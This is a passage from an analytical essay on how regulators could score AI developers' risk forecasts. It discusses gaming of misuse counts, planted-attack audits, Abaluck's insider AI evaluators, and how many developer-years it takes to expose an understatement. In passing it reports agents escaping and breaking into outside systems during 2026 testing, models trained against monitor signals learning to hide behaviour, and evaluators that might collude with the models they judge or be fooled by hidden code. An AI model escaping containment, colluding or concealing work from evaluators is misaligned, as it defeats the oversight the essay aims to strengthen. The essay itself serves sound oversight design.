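In a 2025 report quoted in Schneier on Security's *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, OpenAI says that AI acted as a "force multiplier" for its investigative teams. OpenAI's report covered three months and described ten cases. With weaker tools, the teams would presumably have found fewer cases among the same number of criminals.

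A developer can therefore improve its score on a low forecast by searching less. Suppose 50 networks are misusing its models, and each team of investigators has an independent 20% chance of finding each network in a quarter. One team finds ten on average, and three teams find about 24, because together they have about a 49% chance of finding each one (1 − 0.8³).

The developer has forecast a 10% chance that it will find more than 15 networks. With one team, the true chance is about 3% and the expected Brier score is about 0.03. With three teams, the true chance is over 99% and the expected score is about 0.81. The developer can therefore improve its expected score by disbanding two teams, even though the same 50 networks keep operating. Keeping all three teams and forecasting 99% would have scored even better, but a company may not want to announce that it expects to find so much abuse.

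### Fixes that lower the count and leave the danger

Cutting the monitoring team is the crudest way to lower a count of misuse reports. Developers could also make changes that look like safety improvements, and might believe that they are.

A developer could respond to each report by blocking only the exact request or account involved. This would prevent the same report from coming in again, but an attacker could reword the request, open a new account or switch to another company's model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different AI models at different stages of an operation, which makes switching easy. This does not show that blocked attackers usually continue elsewhere, and nobody appears to have published figures on how many do.

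The clearest example of a narrow fix comes from testing. Days before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's staff shut down the internal service that its agents had taken over, then let the tests resume. This removed the problem the staff had seen but did not make the agents any less likely to try to get out.

Narrowing a definition can lower a count without reducing the danger. BP's reporting rules counted an oil spill only if it exceeded one barrel, and a chemical release only if local agencies required a report. These limits were reasonable for protecting the environment, but a smaller leak could still be a sign of fire risk. Staff filed the releases from the stack as environmental events, which kept them out of the safety figures. AI developers' definitions also change, as Anthropic's capability thresholds did in 2026. Nobody yet scores developers' forecasts, so there is no evidence that a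 developer has narrowed a definition to improve a score. The concern is that scoring would give them an incentive to do so.

A developer could withdraw a dangerous model from customers and keep using it for its own research. Customers' attempts to misuse the model would fall to zero, and users, journalists and academics could not report problems with a model they had no access to. Withdrawing a dangerous model is often right, but employees could still misuse it, a thief could steal it, and its agents could escape, as the break-ins during testing in 2026 showed. Only the developer could count these events until they affected an outsider, and even then the outsider might not notice, as some victims of those break-ins did not.

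Similarly, training a model against a signal that monitors rely on can teach it to hide the monitored behaviour instead of stopping it.

### When a falling count is good news

Scorers should not treat every drop in a count as a trick. People track precursors to prevent harm, and many fixes do prevent it. When BP's workers had fewer falls, fewer people got hurt. If OpenAI closes down a scam network, some people keep their savings, even if the scammers start again elsewhere next month. A scoring scheme that gave no credit for such work would discourage it.

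A genuine fix and a surface fix can produce identical records, however. Take the developer from the first section that puts the chance of a precursor at 20% a year, the chance of catastrophe at 1% if the precursor occurs and at 0.1% if it does not. Its total is 0.28%. A fix that halves the true chance of the precursor, and changes nothing else, gives

0.10 × 1% + 0.90 × 0.1% = 0.19%.

Now suppose the developer only halves its chance of noticing the precursor. Its records show the event in 10% of years, exactly as before, but the chance of catastrophe is still 0.28%. The missing danger is in the years with a clean record. Their chance of catastrophe is now

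(0.10 × 1% + 0.80 × 0.1%) / 0.90 = 0.2%,

or twice what the developer's model says. The two cases differ only in the risk during uneventful years, and catastrophes are too rare for anyone to measure that directly. A scorer therefore needs evidence from outside the count.

### Telling the two apart

Unannounced audits could measure how much misuse a developer misses. Auditors would plant harmless imitations of misuse among real traffic and count how many the developer catches. Suppose it catches ten of 40 planted attempts and records 30 real misuse networks in the same year. If it catches real networks at the same rate as planted attempts, there were about 120. The next year it records only 15. On the same assumption, the true number has halved to about 60 if it still catches ten of 40 planted attempts, but has risen to about 150 if it catches only four.

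Forty planted attempts are too few for a precise estimate. Catching four is consistent with a true detection rate from about 3% to 24%, so the number of networks could be from about 60 to more than 500. With 400 planted attempts and 40 caught, the range would narrow to roughly 110 to 210. The planted attempts also have to resemble real attacks, and the developer must not be able to recognise them as planted. This would be hardest for the rare, skilled attackers who matter most, since auditors know least about how they behave.

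Even a good audit changes nothing if managers ignore it. BP's own auditors reported in 2003 that the Texas City refinery was in poor condition and that managers let safety tasks become overdue. The Chemical Safety Board described the typical response to such findings as "too little, too late". A poor audit result should therefore affect an AI developer's score or a regulator's decisions about the developer.

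**Changing the set of scored indicators** makes it harder for developers to game the score. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model of this kind of gaming, people choose what to improve after they see which measure the regulator has picked. A regulator could remove that advantage by asking for forecasts of 20 indicators and, after the year ends, choosing five at random to score. If a developer had made only five indicators look good, the regulator would have a one in 15,504 chance of picking exactly those five. On average, only 1.25 of them would be scored.

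A proper scoring rule remains proper when the forecasts that count are chosen at random. Each forecast has the same one-in-four chance of counting, so the developer's expected total is a quarter of what it would be if all 20 counted, and honest reports still give the best expected score. The method needs indicators that a developer cannot manipulate all at once. If all 20 depended on the same monitoring team, cutting that team would improve the score of every low forecast.

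Announcing that an indicator no longer counts may lead people to neglect what it measures. At Texas City, if the process safety manager was right, staff neglected safety tasks once the bonus formula dropped them. It would be better to keep every indicator eligible and choose at random which ones count each year. A few should count every year so that outsiders can follow a trend.

**Severity weights** stop a developer from hiding a serious event behind a fall in trivial ones. BP's injury rate counted a death the same as any other injury, and the government's version of the rate left deaths out. Suppose a developer records 100 minor misuse attempts and one serious attempt, then halves the minor ones. A simple count falls from 101 to 51. If the serious attempt counts 100 times as much as a minor one, the total falls from 200 to 150. The developer still gets some credit for reducing minor misuse,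 but preventing the serious attempt instead would lower the total further, to 100.

The weights have to reflect what could have happened as well as what did. If a release from the stack at Texas City hurt nobody, a scale based on injuries would have given it a weight of zero. The NRC avoids this by calculating how close each event came to core damage, but nobody can yet make that calculation for AI. A panel would have to set the weights by judgment, and a developer would have a strong reason to argue that its worst event belonged one grade lower. A few heavily weighted events would also dominate the result, as they do in the NRC's totals.

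A reader could better interpret the number of incidents if developers also published how many investigators they employ, how much of their traffic the investigators search and how long they keep records. If the number of networks found falls while the search stays the same or grows, misuse has probably fallen, or attackers have become better at hiding. If both fall together, the count is weak evidence about misuse. Forecasts could also be conditional on effort, so that a developer forecasts how many networks it will find with three teams, and the scorer cancels the forecast if the developer disbands one. A developer could then escape a bad forecast by cutting a team, so the scorer should publish the cancellation and may need to penalize it.

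Measures of safety effort can also become targets. In 2004, BP's Texas City staff recorded 48,000 safety observations under a programme that covered how people worked but typically not process safety. The refinery's safety consultants also described a "check the box" habit, in which staff ticked off procedures and then forgot about the risk. An AI developer could report thousands of hours spent monitoring traffic where it expected to find no misuse, so a scorer would learn more from the share of planted misuse attempts the developer caught than from the hours it reported.

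## Automated insider forecasts: how many events a scoring scheme needs

Developers can game scores on their own forecasts because they control much of what they are forecasting. One remedy is to have someone else make the forecasts. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, the economist Jason Abaluck (2026) proposes that a government agency or its contractor run AI forecasters, which he calls evaluators, with read-only access to every frontier developer's code, training runs and research notes. Each evaluator would independently estimate the chance of particular dangerous events, such as a biological disaster, within one, three, six and twelve months if the developer carries on as planned.

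Large developers would need permission for training runs and releases whose forecast risk exceeded a set level. Abaluck thinks the most natural response to a high forecast is a pause, which would end once the forecast risk of resuming had stayed low for a fixed period. He prefers this approach to capability thresholds because a threshold may be triggered only after a model has become dangerous, or may measure the wrong ability.

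He does not set a trigger level, though he says that a risk of extinction above 10% within a year would call for immediate action. He also suggests that the headline figure might be the largest of the separate risks, which could understate the overall risk. If five independent risks each stood at 4%, the headline would be 4%, but the chance of at least one disaster would be about 18%.

Since nobody can score evaluators on disasters, Abaluck would first test them on things that happen often, including release dates, the benchmark results of unreleased models and minor security incidents. Some of his test questions are more closely related to catastrophic risk. Anthropic reported that its Mythos Preview model sped up the training of a small neural network about 52 times, compared with four times for a skilled human, and evaluators could forecast the results of the same exercise on larger models.

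### The five parts of a forecast

Abaluck wants every forecast to be as exact as a contract on a prediction market, where people bet on events and someone has to pay out. He lists five things a forecast must specify. The middle column below gives his example, and the last column gives an invented one for a smaller event.

| Part | A biological disaster | A minor security incident |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | OpenAI releases GPT-7 through its general API before 1 June 2028 without enhanced biological safeguards | The developer keeps running its hacking tests under present rules |
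| Outcome and severity | An AI-assisted biological incident kills at least 1 million people | An agent gains access to an outside computer without permission |
| Deadline | 1 June 2029 | Three months from the forecast |
| Place and population | People anywhere in the world | Any organisation except the developer and its contractors |
| The model's causal role | The incident would not have happened without GPT-7, or GPT-7 contributed substantially | The agent took the step itself |

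The forecast in the middle column is conditional, so if OpenAI adds the safeguards, it lapses and nobody can score it. The same happens whenever a high forecast leads to a pause, because the developer never does what the forecast assumed. Only forecasts below the trigger level would regularly resolve. Scoring might therefore eventually expose an evaluator that underestimated a 15% risk as 2%, but not one that overestimated a 2% risk as 15%, because its forecast would stop the release. The frequent test questions partly solve this, provided that nobody pauses anything because of the answers.

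Abaluck concedes that a regulator would want to know how much each possible rule would reduce the risk. He thinks such forecasts would depend too heavily on the details of the rule, so his evaluators would show that some action is needed but not which one.

### Whether AI systems forecast well enough

Abaluck's evidence comes from ForecastBench, an ongoing test in which the Forecasting Research Institute asks AI systems to forecast future events. The questions change every round, so he used two older models to put 2024 and 2025–26 on one scale. Both models had scores for several of the same months, and those scores stayed about 0.015 Brier points apart. He chose the "best" recent model using earlier rounds only, so that picking a model with lucky scores would not inflate the result. The recent models beat the 2024 ones by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.013). He concluded in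 June 2026 that the best AI systems were about as accurate as the median member of the public and still behind superforecasters.

In April, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put superforecasters 0.017 points ahead of LLMs and extrapolated that LLMs would reach parity in November. By July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported several systems that were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. For the top system, from the company Cassi AI, the p-value against equal accuracy was 0.41, so the data gave little reason to think it was worse.

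Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the AI systems are still compared with human scores from a single exercise in 2024. The institute acknowledges this and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) adds that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary table in March, but only one did in April. Good Judgment has a commercial reason to say so, but its point about small samples is fair.

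Contests with live human opponents avoid the stale baseline and also show a close race. Metaculus gave its ten best bots and ten professional forecasters the same 99 questions in early 2026. The bots finished 1.25 points a question behind, with a 95% interval from 4.87 behind to 2.37 ahead. A year earlier they had been 20 points behind. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of 0.26 points in the summer round. On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

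Those results make Abaluck's plan more plausible than it was when he wrote it, but they concern ordinary questions, and his evaluators would face harder ones because every forecast on his dashboard is conditional. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a blog post based on conversations with the institute's researchers, says that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the institute tested them about a year earlier, and that the experts still thought them worse than top superforecasters at these. The post also says that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, which is a worrying bias in a system meant to warn about AI.

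Inside information might make up for this. In the ForecastBench market questions, forecasters see the current betting price, and Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that none of 527 forecasters had clearly beaten that price after correcting for the number tested. An evaluator that has read a laboratory's research notes would have information that bettors lack. Abaluck's first test would examine whether it could use that information, by comparing insider evaluators with public forecasts of the same events. Nobody appears to have run this test yet.

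Such a test would need a few hundred questions. In *Foresight Arena*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) calculate that an 80% chance of detecting a true advantage of 0.02 Brier points over the market requires about 350 resolved questions, while an advantage of 0.01 requires about 1,400. They assume that the questions are independent, about half the events happen, and the forecaster typically differs from the market by 15 percentage points. If five developers each supplied 70 questions a year, there would be enough to test for the larger advantage after about a year. The 99 questions in the Metaculus contest were too few to separate two close teams.

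### Secrets, collusion and concealment

A developer would object that the evaluators might leak its secrets. Abaluck gives the example that if a Claude model read all of OpenAI's code, Anthropic might be able to reconstruct it. He proposes running the evaluators in secure environments with no outgoing connection, where they produce only probabilities and sealed explanations for the regulator. This makes the forecasts less accurate, since the best bots depend on searching the news. An operator could send news in, but any searches the evaluator chose itself would reveal something.

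Abaluck also worries that an evaluator might collude with the models it judges, for example by accepting an offer in return for a reassuring forecast. He would use evaluators built on several companies' models, keep developers from knowing which ones, and treat any detected communication between an evaluator and a developer's models as grounds for harsh intervention. This would be hardest to arrange for the strongest evaluators, because the few companies that make the best models are the ones under scrutiny.

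Using outside forecasters removes the developer's reason to distort its own forecasts but gives it a reason to hide documents. Abaluck proposes large fines, loss of the right to train or release models, and criminal liability for deliberate concealment, along with regular audits to check that the evaluators see everything. He doubts anyone can entirely stop AI models from hiding code from the evaluators, and would have the evaluators allow for that in their forecasts.

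### One assessor for each step

Koessler and colleagues suggest a different defence against convenient estimates, in which a regulator could require a company to split a risk into events and ask separate assessors about each. For a biological attack, one assessor would estimate how much AI helps with the idea, and others would do the same for acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. An assessor who sees only one step can't easily steer the total estimate, and needs to see fewer company secrets than an evaluator that reads everything.

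Splitting a forecast into steps also produces evidence faster. Suppose an attack has five steps, each with a 40% chance of success given that the earlier ones succeeded, so the whole attack succeeds about 1% of the time. A company that reports 25% for each step is forecasting about 0.1% overall. Eleven trials of each step, 55 in all, would typically produce results 20 times as probable under the true figures as under the reported ones. Getting evidence that strong by testing the whole attack would typically take 213 attempts. Nobody can run trials of releasing a weapon, so only some of the steps would get this benefit, and those trials would have to use harmless stand-ins.

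The two proposals fit together. A regulator could assign each of Abaluck's evaluators a single step and use the frequent steps to check them.

### How many developer-years it takes to expose an understatement

Suppose a developer reports a probability p for an event that may happen in any given year, and the true probability is q. An outsider, perhaps an evaluator, reports q. After each year, the scorer divides the probability the outsider gave to that year's outcome by the probability the developer gave it. This ratio is q/p if the event happened and (1 − q)/(1 − p) if it didn't. Multiplying the yearly ratios gives the total weight of evidence for the outsider's forecast over the developer's.

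Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. If q is right, the average evidence from one developer-year is

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

This is also the amount by which the developer's expected logarithmic score falls short of an honest forecast's. A total ratio of 20 is a reasonable standard of proof, because if the developer's forecast is correct, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, however often the scorer checks. Dividing ln 20, about 3.0, by the average yearly evidence gives the typical number of years of records needed. The table shows this number for a developer that reports a tenth of the true risk.

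| True yearly chance | Reported chance | Average evidence per developer-year | Developer-years to reach a ratio of 20 | Years with five developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 0.144 | 21 | 4 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.0141 | 213 | 43 |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.0014 | 2,135 | 427 |

In the middle row, an event multiplies the ratio by ten and a developer-year without one multiplies it by 0.991, so two events within about 180 developer-years bring it to at least 20. But events come irregularly, and after 213 developer-years the ratio has only about a 36% chance of being 20 or more. For an 80% chance, the scorer needs about 430 developer-years, or 86 years of five developers. Smaller lies take longer to detect. A developer that reported 0.5% instead of 1% would typically go undetected for about 1,540 developer-years.

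Comparing average Brier scores would be a worse test. By Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's formula, which is only approximate for rare events, an honest 1% forecast would need roughly 3,000 developer-years of data to beat a false 0.1% forecast with 80% reliability. The data would have to show that the true rate is above 0.55%, where the two forecasts score equally well, and not merely that 1% fits the record better than 0.1%.

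A quiet record doesn't help much either. If five developers go ten years without the event, the highest yearly rate that would still produce such a record one time in 20 is

1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058,

or about 6%. So 50 clean developer-years can't rule out a rate nearly 60 times the reported 0.1%.

These figures assume that the scorer can see the event itself. If the event is a hidden dangerous state, the scorer has to rely on a precursor, whose probability is b + (a − b)p by the formula for worn generators. Suppose the precursor appears in 90% of cases when the state holds (a = 0.9) and in 2% when it doesn't (b = 0.02). A true 1% chance of the state then implies a 2.88% chance of the precursor, and a reported 0.1% implies 2.09%. Distinguishing these two precursor rates takes about 2,180 observations, ten times as many as before, because more than two thirds of the precursors would be false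 alarms. If better definitions cut the false-alarm rate to 0.2%, about 460 observations would be enough.

### What an understatement costs the developer

A scorer might hope to deter false reports without ever proving one, since a proper scoring rule makes them cost something on average. For rare events the cost is tiny. Suppose a regulator fines each developer its Brier score times $1 billion. A developer that believes 1% and reports 0.1% adds

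(0.01 − 0.001)² × $1 billion = $81,000

to its expected fine. An honest report already has an expected fine of $9.9 million, so lying raises the bill by less than 1%. If a pause or a delayed release would cost the developer $10 million a day, $81,000 is what it would lose in 12 minutes.

Raising the stakes quickly becomes impractical. To make the same false report cost $10 million on average, the regulator would have to charge about $123 billion a point, and an honest developer would owe nearly all of that if the event happened. The logarithmic score needs much lower stakes. At $1 billion a point, reporting 0.1% costs about $14 million on average. But an honest developer that reported 1% would owe $4.6 billion after the event, which no company would agree to and some could not pay.

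Giving a prize only to the most accurate developer would make the score matter more, but it would also encourage dishonest forecasts. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) points out that forecasters can often improve their chance of finishing first by reporting extreme beliefs. With ten independent events that each have a 1% chance, a developer that reported 0% every time would beat an honest rival about 90% of the time. The paper offers a selection method that keeps forecasters truthful. The method becomes more likely to pick the most accurate forecaster as the number of events grows, but a scheme for catastrophes would have few events to score.

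Using Abaluck's evaluators would avoid some of this, because an evaluator has no product to release and so needs less deterrence. The financial penalties would then be for developers who withhold information from the evaluators, and large fixed penalties make more sense for that than a fine per Brier point.

### Pooling, more questions and longer records

Scorers can try to shorten these waits in several ways, including pooling developers' records, as in the table's last column. But the pooled figure of 43 years assumes that all five developers understate their risk equally. If only one does, the others' records provide no evidence about its forecast, and detecting its understatement takes the full 213 years.

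Asking more questions also helps when scoring a single developer. If a developer forecasts 20 independent events, each with a true chance of 1%, and reports 0.1% for all of them, its own record would typically be enough to detect the understatement in about 11 years. Asking the same question more often barely helps, because the number of events stays the same. Splitting a yearly 10% question into twelve monthly ones only cuts the typical wait from 21 developer-years to 20.

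Frequent events are much more informative than rare ones. If a developer forecasts ten minor security incidents a year but averages 20, one year of data would typically be enough to show that its forecast was too low. Abaluck's validation questions have this advantage, though accuracy about common events may not carry over to catastrophes.

Longer records help only while the older evidence is still relevant to current models. If evidence loses half its relevance each year because developers replace their models, even an endless record provides no more evidence than two fresh years (1 + ½ + ¼ and so on), or ten developer-years for five developers. That would not be enough to detect a tenfold understatement of a 10% risk.

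### When events share a cause

All these remedies depend on events being independent, and in 2026 several were not. One contractor's configuration error lay behind all four of Anthropic's break-ins. A rough allowance for such links comes from survey statistics. If m observations each have a correlation ρ with one another, they carry about as much information as

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With five developers and a correlation of 0.3, that is 2.3 developers, and the 43-year wait becomes about 94. A hundred developers would be worth only 3.3. The 20 questions that exposed a false forecast in 11 years would take about 71 at the same correlation.

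Ignoring a shared cause can also unfairly penalise an honest developer. If four developers each correctly forecast a 0.1% chance of an incident, one faulty test environment could still cause an incident at all four. A scorer who treated those incidents as independent would favour an outsider's mistaken forecast of 1% by about 10,000 to one.

Forecasters can also share mistakes. Some of the experts who contributed to the Astral Codex Ten post think the misses on AI progress from 2022 to 2026 may be "one big correlated failure". If so, agreement among ten evaluators trained on similar text would offer little reassurance. Adding evaluators indiscriminately can also make forecasts worse. According to Wilson, a team of all 274 bots in the summer contest finished 12 points behind the professionals, while the ten best bots almost matched them.

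A regulator can recover some of the lost evidence by choosing questions that a single failure couldn't settle all at once. For example, a benchmark result at one company, a theft at another and a release date at a third share fewer causes than five hacking tests built by the same contractor.
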